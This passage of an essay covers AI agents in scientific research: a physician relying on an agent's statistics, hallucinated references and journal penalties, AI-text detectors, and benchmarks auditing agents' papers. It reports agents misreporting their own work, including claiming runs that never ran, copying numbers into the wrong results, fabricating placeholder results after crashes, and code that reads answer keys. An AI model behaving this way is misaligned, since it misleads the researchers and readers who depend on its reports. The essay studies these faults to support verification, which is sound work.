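| Counts them as not readmitted | 30 of 200 (15%) | 38 of 200 (19%) | 4 points |
| Leaves them out | 30 of 160 (18.75%) | 38 of 190 (20%) | 1.25 points |

Leaving out patients who were lost to follow-up isn't automatically right either, because they may differ from those who stayed. But most of the apparent benefit comes from a choice the physician doesn't know about. If a reviewer asked her to defend the four points, she could only reply that the agent had calculated them, so she has no grounds for her main claim even though her disclosure is accurate.

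She could get some without learning to program. If she compared the group sizes in the results with her own list of patients, she would see that the analysis included people whose outcome nobody knew. She could also run the code on invented data in which the treatment does nothing. If 20% of the patients with known outcomes were readmitted in both groups, and each group lost as many patients as in the real trial, the code would count 32 of 200 readmitted on the treatment and 38 of 200 on usual care, and report a false benefit of three percentage points. The test works only if the invented data include lost patients, so she has to understand the trial's design well enough to think of including them. A decision record like Trattner's could also have listed the choice in plain language.

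She could not tell from these checks whether a more complicated model had adjusted correctly for age and earlier illness. She would need a statistician for that claim, or she could drop it from the paper.

### The reply from co-authorship

A critic could answer that this standard would disqualify much medical research. Physicians have long put their names to papers whose statistics they could not follow, because a statistician had done the analysis. Levy, cited by Mirończuk, argues similarly that it is inconsistent to exclude AI from authorship because it cannot answer for the whole paper, since often nobody in a large scientific collaboration can either.

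For this reason, it is unreasonable to demand that every author understand everything, and ICMJE does not. It asks authors to know which co-author is responsible for each part and to have confidence in the integrity of one another's contributions. Mirończuk also accepts this point, and requires each person to have warrant only for the claims in their own contribution.

The physician's case is different because nobody on the paper understands the analysis. When she relied on a statistician, the statistician could answer a reviewer's question about the lost patients or work out the answer. If an agent replaces the statistician and nobody examines its code, no author can answer that question. Adding a statistician who reviews the code as a co-author would help, even if the agent wrote every line, but adding three more physicians would not.

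The critic can also point out that statisticians rely on software whose code they have never read. But many people have used a standard statistical package on many datasets, so its errors have had a chance to come to light, while an agent's script may have had no users before this study. The script may well call a standard function, which the authors can trust as much as anyone does, but the mistake about the lost patients would be in the lines that prepared the data for that function.

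A measured track record could change this. If agents had made fewer serious errors than statisticians across hundreds of similar trials, the physician could cite that error rate as a reason to believe her result, as laboratories cite the accuracy of a blood test. Mirończuk's standard seems to rule this out as a full defence, because she still could not reconstruct the reasoning. That looks too strict for a clinical trial, since a reliable figure helps patients whether or not the author can explain the code. Philosophers have a better case for this standard. The philosophy of science journal BJPS (2026) bases its restrictive AI policy on the view that philosophy aims to cultivate understanding and not merely to generate truths.

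Even a very low error rate would not remove the physician's duty under ICMJE's fourth criterion, and neither does the blood test. If a reader noticed the 50 lost patients after publication, the physician would have to make sure the problem was investigated and resolved. She would need the data, the code and someone able to read it, and it would be safer to find that person before the paper influenced anyone's treatment.

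## arXiv and NeurIPS: penalties for unchecked or undeclared AI text

Editors can seldom prove that authors failed to check an AI's work. A hallucinated reference, which is a citation to a work that a language model made up, comes close to proof because anyone who looked for the work would have found nothing. ICLR rejected submissions to its 2026 conference over such references, and in May 2026 arXiv announced one-year suspensions for them. One track of NeurIPS rejected papers because a detector classed most of their text as AI-written, which is much harder for an outsider to confirm than a hallucinated reference.

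### Counting references to works that do not exist

GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and false references, published two of the best-known counts of such references. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* (Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, December 2025) reported that 50 of 300 submissions scanned had at least one hallucinated reference. Three to five reviewers had already read each paper, and most had missed the problem. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, January 2026) covered 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and listed 100 hallucinated references in 51 of them, about 1% of those scanned.

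The company's software flags every reference it cannot find online, and a person then decides whether the error looks like one a model would make. The company counts titles blended from several real papers and invented authors, but not misspelt titles or dead links. Some entries are clearly fabricated, such as a work by "John Doe and Jane Smith". Others are real papers with the wrong authors, so the count includes more than nonexistent works. One team whose paper was listed replied that it had meant to cite a real article with a different title, and supplied the correct reference.

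GPTZero benefits from alarming numbers, and both posts promote its product, but it published the references, so anyone can check them. The ICLR figure is a poor guide to the whole conference, because one in six of roughly 20,000 submissions would be more than 3,000 papers, and Esau and colleagues expected to find hundreds. ICLR eventually desk-rejected 779 submissions, or about 4%, for all reasons combined. Authors withdrew another 5,042, and some of those may also have had false references.

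Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found hallucinated references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. They found that the problem was growing, with half of those papers coming from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives. Some real references never match a database, for instance because software garbled the title, so they used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed any increase above it to language models. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server for the social sciences. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four archives for 2025.

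Such totals depend heavily on the method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' study with one in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, between 2023 and early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many in that archive for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* study verified only references with a standard identifier, which an invented reference may well lack.

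### How ICLR and NeurIPS responded

ICLR treated a confirmed hallucinated reference as grounds for desk rejection. Its software compared each submission's references with bibliographic databases and a web search (ICLR, 2026). The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and programme chairs checked them again. At least three people reviewed every flagged paper, and authors could appeal.

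Human checking is important when identifying hallucinated references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, began with 464 suspect references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated.

NeurIPS had already published the papers GPTZero listed, and its board was more lenient. The board said that false references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and that authors might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the citation. Reviewers in 2025 were told to flag hallucinations, but the board announced no penalty for the listed papers in its statement.

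### Whether a false reference discredits the results

Jessica quotes and rejects the board's statement in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog. She argues that references are evidence for a paper's claims, so conferences should treat an invented reference as seriously as an invented experimental result. Machine-learning researchers know that models make things up, so she concludes that getting the facts right is not a priority for those who still don't check.

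Her own post also includes a good example that supports the other side. Just before a deadline, a friend of hers asked a model to fix the formatting of a complete, correct reference list. The model added a nonexistent paper and named the friend as one of its authors. The friend was careless, but the mistake happened after the research was finished and did not affect the experiments.

A single invented reference in a paper shows that nobody looked it up after the last edit. TechCrunch's *Irony alert* defends the NeurIPS papers by arguing that 100 false references are very few when each paper cites dozens of works, but that comparison doesn't show whether authors checked their lists.

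It is harder to infer anything about the numbers from the false reference. Zhao and colleagues found a hallucinated-reference rate of 2.2% in 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. So these references tend to appear alongside other faults, although moderators may have rejected some manuscripts because of the references themselves.

But most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This pattern is more consistent with authors accepting a few suggestions from a model than with authors letting it write everything. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the results in these papers were also wrong.

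A false reference therefore justifies asking for the code and data, but not concluding that the results are false. One commenter on Jessica's post sensibly suggests rejecting the paper but letting the authors resubmit, provided they remove any doubt about the rest of it. How to verify the numbers is a separate problem, because a paper can have correct references and wrong tables. Checking references would not have revealed, for example, the overlap between training and test data in the paper by Sakana AI's system.

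### arXiv's one-year suspension

On May 14, 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty on X. Dietterich (2026) began by citing an existing rule that each author who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however the authors produced them. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check a model's output, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". He told Nature that arXiv had punished such cases before but had no standard penalty until recently.

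Dietterich's examples of such evidence were hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to revise a 200-word summary or an instruction to replace the illustrative data in a table with the real numbers from the experiments. An instruction to replace the data is direct evidence that the paper's numbers may be made up, while a hallucinated reference is only indirect evidence of this.

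A case can start with arXiv's detection software or with a complaint from a reader. Dietterich told 404 Media that a moderator must then document the problem, and the section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the penalty. Authors can appeal. Dietterich acknowledged on X that both the software and the moderators could be biased, and invited researchers to study the process.

The suspension lasts a year. Dietterich wrote that arXiv will then take the author's work only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. He gave no end date, and Ars Technica (2026) called the requirement permanent. In July Steinn Sigurdsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). He said suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases". It typically lifts that condition after three peer-reviewed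 papers.

This makes a large difference to researchers who normally post a paper months before a journal accepts it. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread, not on a formal arXiv page. arXiv should write down a rule this severe in one place and state how long the penalty lasts.

arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be on the paper. Sigurdsson calls adding someone without their knowledge major misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the person's institution. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the collaboration find and discipline whoever posted the paper, though it might also suspend that person itself.

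ScienceAlert objects that banning dozens of people for one colleague's reference is harsh, since specialists have to trust one another. It adds that arXiv has no equivalent ban for illogical arguments or poor evidence. The argument about trust is strong for a statistical model that only one author understands, but weaker for a reference list, which any co-author can check without special knowledge.

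### Who the rule catches

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule widely. He told Times Higher Education (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026) that staff would have to judge every case and answer the appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, authors would have little to fear.

The numbers support him. arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026. If 3.6% of them contained a few hallucinated references, in line with the rise Zhao and colleagues measured, that would be about 1,000 papers that month. Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of hallucinated references in submissions got past arXiv's moderators in the period they studied.

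A few suspensions could still help if a small group causes much of the trouble. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature that he has informal evidence of this for low-quality AI papers in general. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes the rule as a measure against paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of papers. Hallucinated references are spread across a much larger group of authors, so the rule is better suited to paper mills than to ordinary researchers in a hurry.

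A more basic objection is that the rule catches only careless authors. Someone who fabricates an experiment can run the references through a free checker and delete any remarks the model left in the text. Honest authors with better tools will also leave less evidence of unchecked text. Tay tested 100 references from two academic search tools, which retrieve real papers before citing them, and found that none were invented. Such tools can still cite a real paper for a claim it does not support.

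The rule still has some use, because carelessness is common and the check takes little effort. But a clean reference list will become weaker evidence that anyone verified the research, especially when an agent can check its own citations. Similarly, Sigurdsson expects arXiv's detection tools to be useful only for a short time, because models change and users adapt.

### The NeurIPS position paper track

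Position papers argue for a view and usually report few experiments. The NeurIPS 2026 track for these papers allowed AI in the underlying research but required people to write the paper itself. When writing, authors could use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and they had to declare how they had used it.

To enforce this, the chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram divides a paper into windows of text, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags any window whose probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a score of 100% does not mean that AI wrote every word.

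With Pangram's usual windows of 250 to 350 words, 273 of 969 submissions scored 100%. A window that long could be flagged because of a short AI-written passage, so the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The detector also missed more AI text. All ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored 100% with the long windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the shorter ones.

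The chairs then combined the scores with other information:

| Decision | Score | Other grounds | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection, normally without appeal | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Desk rejection, normally without appeal | At least 80% | An author had another desk rejection, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one above this score | 79 |
| Desk rejection, normally without appeal | At least 50% | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 |
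| Desk rejection unless the authors proved compliance | 80% to just under 90% | None | 123 |

The chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) outright, but they took no action on about half of the roughly 600 papers that scored at least 50% with the shorter windows.

The chairs argue that AI text can differ from what its authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to check it. Some authors may verify every line, but a reader cannot tell them from those who verify nothing. Because there were so many apparent violations, the chairs were unwilling to rely on declarations. They also saw little benefit in having AI write a paper whose purpose is to make an argument.

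The 123 authors or teams with a conditional notice had until June 15 to show a version history with a draft from before the AI edits, one from just after them, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. A version history is better evidence than a detector score, but only authors who kept their drafts could supply one.

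The treatment of the 22 papers is the hardest to defend. Suppose two authors' papers each score 60% on the detector. One author declares AI copy-editing, and the paper goes on to review. The other declares no AI use, and the paper is rejected without a normal appeal. That penalty is deserved if the denial is false, but if the detector is wrong, an honest author is punished, and future authors will learn to declare some AI use to protect themselves. The group also includes people who made no declaration, which is a different fault from making a false one.

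### How many honest authors a detector flags

The chairs cite audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags, below 0.1%. As a control, they ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed, and none reached 50%. Zero false positives in 159 papers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%, by the rule of three (3 divided by the sample size).

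Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and the detector catches 70% of those that break the rule. The number of honest authors it flags depends on the false-positive rate, but the chance that a flagged author is honest also depends on how common violations are:

| Papers that break the rule | False-positive rate | Violations caught | Honest papers flagged | Honest share of flagged papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
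| 200 | 0.1% | 140 | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 1.9% | 140 | 15 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 14 | 19 | 57% |

Very many position-track submissions had very high scores, so the track probably resembled the upper rows, and most of the 178 rejections were probably correct. A much larger share of the same detector's flags would be wrong at a venue where few authors broke the rule, even if its false-positive rate stayed the same.

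Papers from 2022 also differ from papers by honest authors in 2026, who may have used AI for permitted copy-editing. The chairs tested AI edits on ten passages of about 100 words, and Pangram flagged none of the clearly permitted ones. Ten passages are too few to establish a low error rate, because even if Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of such passages, it would still flag none out of ten about 6% of the time.

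A paper reaches 80% only if many of its windows are flagged, which protects authors from isolated errors. It offers less protection to someone whose ordinary style resembles a model's, because the detector could make the same mistake throughout the paper and again in that person's next one. A second flagged paper is therefore weaker confirmation than the chairs' rules imply. Letting authors appeal all 178 rejections would have been a modest burden for a process that could wrongly accuse people of breaking a promise.

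### Why ICLR did not decide on scores alone

ICLR also ran detectors on its 2026 submissions, but only to choose which papers to examine more closely. In its response to complaints about AI-generated papers, ICLR said it would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or hallucinated references. An author can answer a charge of hallucinated references by producing the cited work, but can't refute a detector's probability score for a paragraph in the same way.

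ICLR could show this restraint because it permitted AI writing as long as authors disclosed it. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports a Pangram scan in which 9% of ICLR submissions had more than half AI text. That would be about 1,750 papers, and a high score alone did not show that any of them had broken the rules. The NeurIPS track had made AI-written prose itself an offence, so it had little evidence to use besides detector scores.

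ICML took a similar view of evidence when it enforced a ban on AI-written reviews. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), it used no general text detectors, and a person verified every flagged review. It still found 795 reviews that broke the ban, written by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

But ICLR's caution meant that it enforced its disclosure rule on authors largely by looking for nonexistent references, so a team that hid an agent's work but checked its citations ran little risk. The NeurIPS rule would also have missed that team if its members had written up the agent's results by hand, yet it would have caught Schwartz for letting Claude write his physics paper, even though he then spent hours checking its central formula.

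## Into the Unknown: tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

Checking whether the numbers in a paper's tables came from the experiments it describes requires the agent's own files, which readers seldom see. Text detectors and reference checks cannot show this. In October 2026, a new benchmark made these files public for 135 papers by AI research agents, and a second team used them to trace individual numbers. Most of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files, but as the value of something else.

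### Fifteen open problems, three gates

Ten scientists, most of them from US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers for *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published on any of these directions. The fields include quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science. About half of the directions are exploratory. In one of these, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and has to work out which experiments would answer that.

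Nine agents attempted all 15 problems with no time limit. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with its own code and logs. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it, up to five times, until it judged its work complete. The task description stated all the conditions for passing, including that every number in the new paper had to match an entry in the logs.

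GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, acted as the LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades other work. It checked each submission against a list of criteria at three gates:

- integrity: whether the paper truthfully describes what the agent did
- completeness: whether the agent supplied all the required files and records
- scientific standard: whether the work meets the conditions the scientist set

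A submission passes a gate only if it meets every criterion. The judge graded each criterion four times, and a criterion counted as met if it passed at least three of those gradings.

Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity gate. Only one of those, from GPT-6 Astra, was also complete, and no submission met the scientific standard.

| Agent | Passed the integrity gate (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met |
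|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

The all-or-nothing rule makes the top agents look further apart than they are. Each submission had to meet about 18 integrity criteria. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, would meet all 18 only about 15% of the time (0.9^18). If the rule had required only 90% of the criteria, the top three agents would have had 13, 9 and 9 passing submissions. The other six agents would still have had none, so the rule's strictness does not explain their failures.

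The judge most often complained that the code did not match the paper (90 submissions), that the evidence contradicted reported numbers (85), and that the paper claimed work the agent had not done (68). Only two submissions contained hard-coded results, meaning numbers typed into a program and presented as its output.

Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the agents' run histories, and in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two values of a setting, but its launch script scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but based it on the launch script instead of the plan, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started.

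### What the judge objected to

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, went back through all 540 judgments (four for each of the 135 submissions) to see which integrity criteria the papers failed. Some of the failure rates were:

| Criterion | Failed |
|---|---|
| The code does what the paper describes | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded outputs | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
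| The agent followed the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
| Statements about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| The comparison with baselines is honest | 8% |
| The paper does not report results selectively | 5% |
| The code contains no hard-coded results | 1% |

In many of the failures, the reported number was close to the real one. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

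*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found a cruder fault in agents a year earlier. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out ten machine-learning projects and in eight of them reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. Often, after a program crashed or failed to install, the agent generated plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions forbade this. The two studies used different tasks and categories, so comparing them does not establish a trend. But a check designed for the 2025 fault, such as a search for made-up data, would miss most of the faults the judge found in 2026.

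### Real numbers in the wrong place

For each paper, the judge applied only two or three criteria to reported numbers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. The annotators saw each number in its sentence or table, with the three closest matches from the agent's files, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
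| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

The files did not support 53 of the numbers, and 47 of those 53 had a wrong source. The sample deliberately included many numbers that the team's own software had already accepted. After adjusting for this, the team estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers, or about four in five, had a wrong source. It calls these numbers misattributed. Examples include:

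- an error of 0.045 that the files record as the standard deviation of a different run
- a score of 0.9992 for the new method that belonged to the baseline
- an "average over three seeds" that came from a single seed
- an overhead multiplier of 1.57 whose only match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds

Some of the six numbers without a match came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and never saved them, so they were not necessarily invented.

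Both annotators were members of the research team. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled. Before that comparison, the first annotator had changed four labels after an AI assistant pointed out that they broke the written rules. Without those changes, the two annotators would have agreed on 41.

### Why searching for the value fails

Automatically checking that each reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files cannot catch misattributed numbers, because those appear in the files too. In the two samples, this check accepted 87% and 95% of the numbers that the annotators had found unsupported.

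Checking whether a reported number appears anywhere in an agent's files can also accept numbers that are certainly wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues added seven to the last digit of reported values, so that 0.4583 would become 0.4590. Of the altered values, 88% still matched a number in the files, because an agent's files can contain thousands of numbers.

This test also casts some doubt on the four-in-five estimate. An invented number would usually match something in the files by coincidence too, so the annotators would have labelled it "wrong source". The multiplier of 1.57 is probably such a case, since an agent is unlikely to have copied it from a timer. The estimate therefore shows that unsupported numbers usually occur in the files, but not that the agents took them from there. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues report only a few matches with unrelated lines like the timer, and a standard deviation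 printed as an average looks like a copying mistake. Misattribution is still the most likely explanation for most of the 47, though the exact share is less certain than 81% suggests.

The distinction matters because the two faults have different remedies. An agent that invents results needs closer supervision or replacement. If an agent copies real results into the wrong cells, a script that inserts numbers directly from the result files would prevent most of the errors.

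### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tests, in four steps, whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It contains no language model, so it gives the same answer every time. It reads every number in the paper that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It accepts only result files and logs as evidence, because an agent's own text or code does not prove that an experiment produced a number.

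1. The program looks for entries that round to the reported value. If the paper gives a value v with d decimal places, an entry u matches when |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d). For percentages it also tries 100 × u, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%. It then sets aside matches from bulk data, such as tables with hundreds of rows, because papers rarely quote those directly.

2. It scores how well each remaining match fits the context. Let C be the set of words around the number in the paper and E the set of words in the entry's name, line and file path. The score is the number of words in both sets, divided by √(words in either set) × √(words in C). The best match needs a score of at least 0.12.

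3. It repeats the scoring with up to ten decoys, which are the same claim with a slightly different value. For 0.8749 the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out the true value. With ten decoys, the program computes p = (1 + the number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11. A number passes if p is at most 0.1. If no decoy does as well, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. A single equally good decoy raises it to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the number fails.

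4. It gives a verdict. A number that passes both tests is "certified". If nothing matches in step 1, or only bulk data does, the number is "untraced". All others are "unattributed".

The threshold in step 2 is low. Suppose nine words surround a number and an entry contains four. If they share one word, the two sets contain 12 different words, and the score is 1/(√12 × √9), or about 0.10. If they share two, the sets contain 11 different words, and the score is 2/(√11 × √9), or about 0.20, which is enough to meet the threshold.

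Two numbers from the labelled papers show the difference between finding a value and finding its source. The first paper reports a "half-chain entropy" that rises to 0.8749 bits, and the second reports 0.1000 for an encoder for raw sensor data.

| | 0.8749 | 0.1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 24 |
| Best match | "half_chain_entropy_bits", 0.87487 | A configuration setting |
| Context score | 0.38 | 0.11 |
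| Decoys that score as high | None | Not decisive, because the score is too low |
| Verdict | Certified | Unattributed |
| Annotators' label | Traceable | Wrong source |

A plain search would have accepted both, and would have found far more matches for the wrong one.

The context score is the main protection against misattribution, and the decoys protect against coincidental matches. With the context score alone, the program would have certified 19% of the deliberately altered values. With the decoys added, it certified 1.3%.

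### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and the annotators had found 78 of those traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On papers the team had set aside until it finalized the rules, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The checker achieves this by leaving most numbers undecided. It certifies only about 23% of them, roughly a third of those that are traceable. In a paper with 100 numbers, judging by the two samples, between 44 and 55 of the 77 uncertified numbers would also be traceable, so an editor who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong about most of them.

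The missed numbers had ordinary explanations. Some sentences reported several results at once, which reduced their word overlap with the correct entry. In other cases, the files held a dense grid of similar values, or a vaguely named log line scored higher than the correct entry.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the annotators had seen. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, more than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. The model and the checker work well together. On data that the team had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

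The team then ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are, but the checker evidently also works better on some agents' files than on others, perhaps because the entries in those files have clearer names. If 92% of certified numbers are traceable, the checker must have found at least 70% of GPT-6 Astra's traceable numbers (0.76 × 0.92), twice its overall rate. GPT-6 Astra's 76% comes from only four papers, with about 28 checkable numbers each.

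The judge found that Claude Opus 5.5's checked papers met 93% of the integrity criteria, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge had looked at only a few headline values, and each paper contained about 150 checkable numbers. The headline values may be right while many of the others are hard to trace. The team read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable, but the agent had calculated others while writing and had not saved them to any file.

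### A second judge passed twice as many

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the most successful agent, so it may have favoured its own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions, criteria and scoring code. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges disagreed on 8 submissions, 7 of which Claude passed.

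| Developer of the agent | Submissions | Criteria failed, first judge | Criteria failed, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges put OpenAI's agents first, which is good evidence that favouritism does not explain GPT-6 Astra's rank. The second judge, an Anthropic model, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents in percentage points, but OpenAI's agents had little room to improve, and their failure rate fell by a larger proportion. With only 30 submissions, the differences between developers could also be due to chance.

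Repeating the first judge's grading would not have revealed the disagreement between the two judges, because the first judge changed its integrity verdict on only 11 of the 135 submissions over four gradings. A judge can be consistently too strict or too lenient, and nobody has settled which of the two judges was closer to the truth. Lee and colleagues found that the first judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had met its research goal. But the scientists judged the papers, so their answers can't confirm what the judge found in the code and logs. "21 of 135" is therefore one judge's result, and another judge might have passed noticeably more submissions.

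### When the number is right but the method is not

A paper can report exactly what its code produced and still describe the wrong experiment. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in the output of AutoSOTA, a system whose agents try to improve on published machine-learning methods. AutoSOTA has released 188 repositories, each meant to contain an agent's report, its code and its results. The team excluded 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable, and audited the other 96. Claude models flagged possible mismatches between report and code, and three of the researchers checked each one. The team also had agents rerun the experiments.

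| Outcome | Repositories (of 96) |
|---|---|
| At least one mismatch between report and code | 28 (29%) |
| The rerun reproduced the reported results | 33 (34%) |
| No mismatch, and the rerun reproduced the results | 25 (26%) |

Eight repositories reproduced their numbers even though the code did not match the report, so a check that only reran the code would have passed all eight. The most common mismatch was a method that differed substantially from its description (10 cases). In one repository, the report credited a drop in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to a technique that the code did not contain. The second most common was leakage of test data or answers into training or tuning (7 cases), the same kind of fault as the overlap in the paper by Sakana AI's system. Only one repository had hard-coded results.

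The 63 repositories that did not reproduce did not necessarily report false results. In one, the file that should have held a trained model was a web page saved under the wrong name, so the auditors could run only the last stage. They got an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24, but this partial run was not enough to determine whether the reported score was correct.

In the benchmark, the judge found a mismatch between paper and code in two thirds of the submissions. The 29% is also hard to compare with that figure because AutoSOTA's agents mostly modified existing code and the exclusions removed nearly half of the repositories.

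Shen and colleagues also built an automated auditor, ReAgent, which reads the code and reruns the experiments. Their published rates imply that it found 23 of the 28 repositories with mismatches but wrongly flagged 16 others. That is accurate enough to help an editor decide where to look first, but not to justify rejecting a paper.

A larger project had the same problem. The preprint *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents that wrote studies over twelve weeks and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Audits reproduced every headline finding they tested by recomputing it from those files. But when an agent acting as journal editor read the code behind three submissions, it found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A third agent then audited its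 own study and found leaked answers. Without the leak, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, though a ledger could have correctly traced the 91.7% to its output file.

### A routine for authors

These cases suggest that authors whose agent ran the experiments and drafted the paper should first freeze the evidence, so that nothing changes during the check. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which used Claude to run its worked example, archived the complete folder from that run, with a fixed list of claims, the raw outputs and a hash for every file.

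1. Recompute the main results from raw output, such as individual predictions or measurements, before any averaging. A new script is better than the agent's own, which would repeat its mistakes. The authors should also compare the list of runs with the original plan. This would have exposed Claude Fable 5's four missing experiments, and it may show that the agent ran something many times and reported only the best result.

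2. Trace each headline number, meaning every number in the abstract, the conclusions and the main tables. The record should name the file and line, the run, the dataset and the metric, and state whether the value is an average, a standard deviation or a single run. A ledger like Sánchez's can hold these details. In that study, a program can also rebuild every table from the frozen results, identical to the last byte. For the remaining numbers, authors can check a random sample. If 60 numbers contain no error, the error rate among the rest is probably below 5% (3/60).

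3. Compare the code with the method section, sentence by sentence. For each statement about the data, the formula, the baseline or the number of seeds, somebody should be able to point to the line that carries it out. A traced number can still be meaningless, so this step deserves the most time.

4. Test the arithmetic in the final text, including totals, percentages and differences. This comes last because late edits, by people or by models, can introduce new errors.

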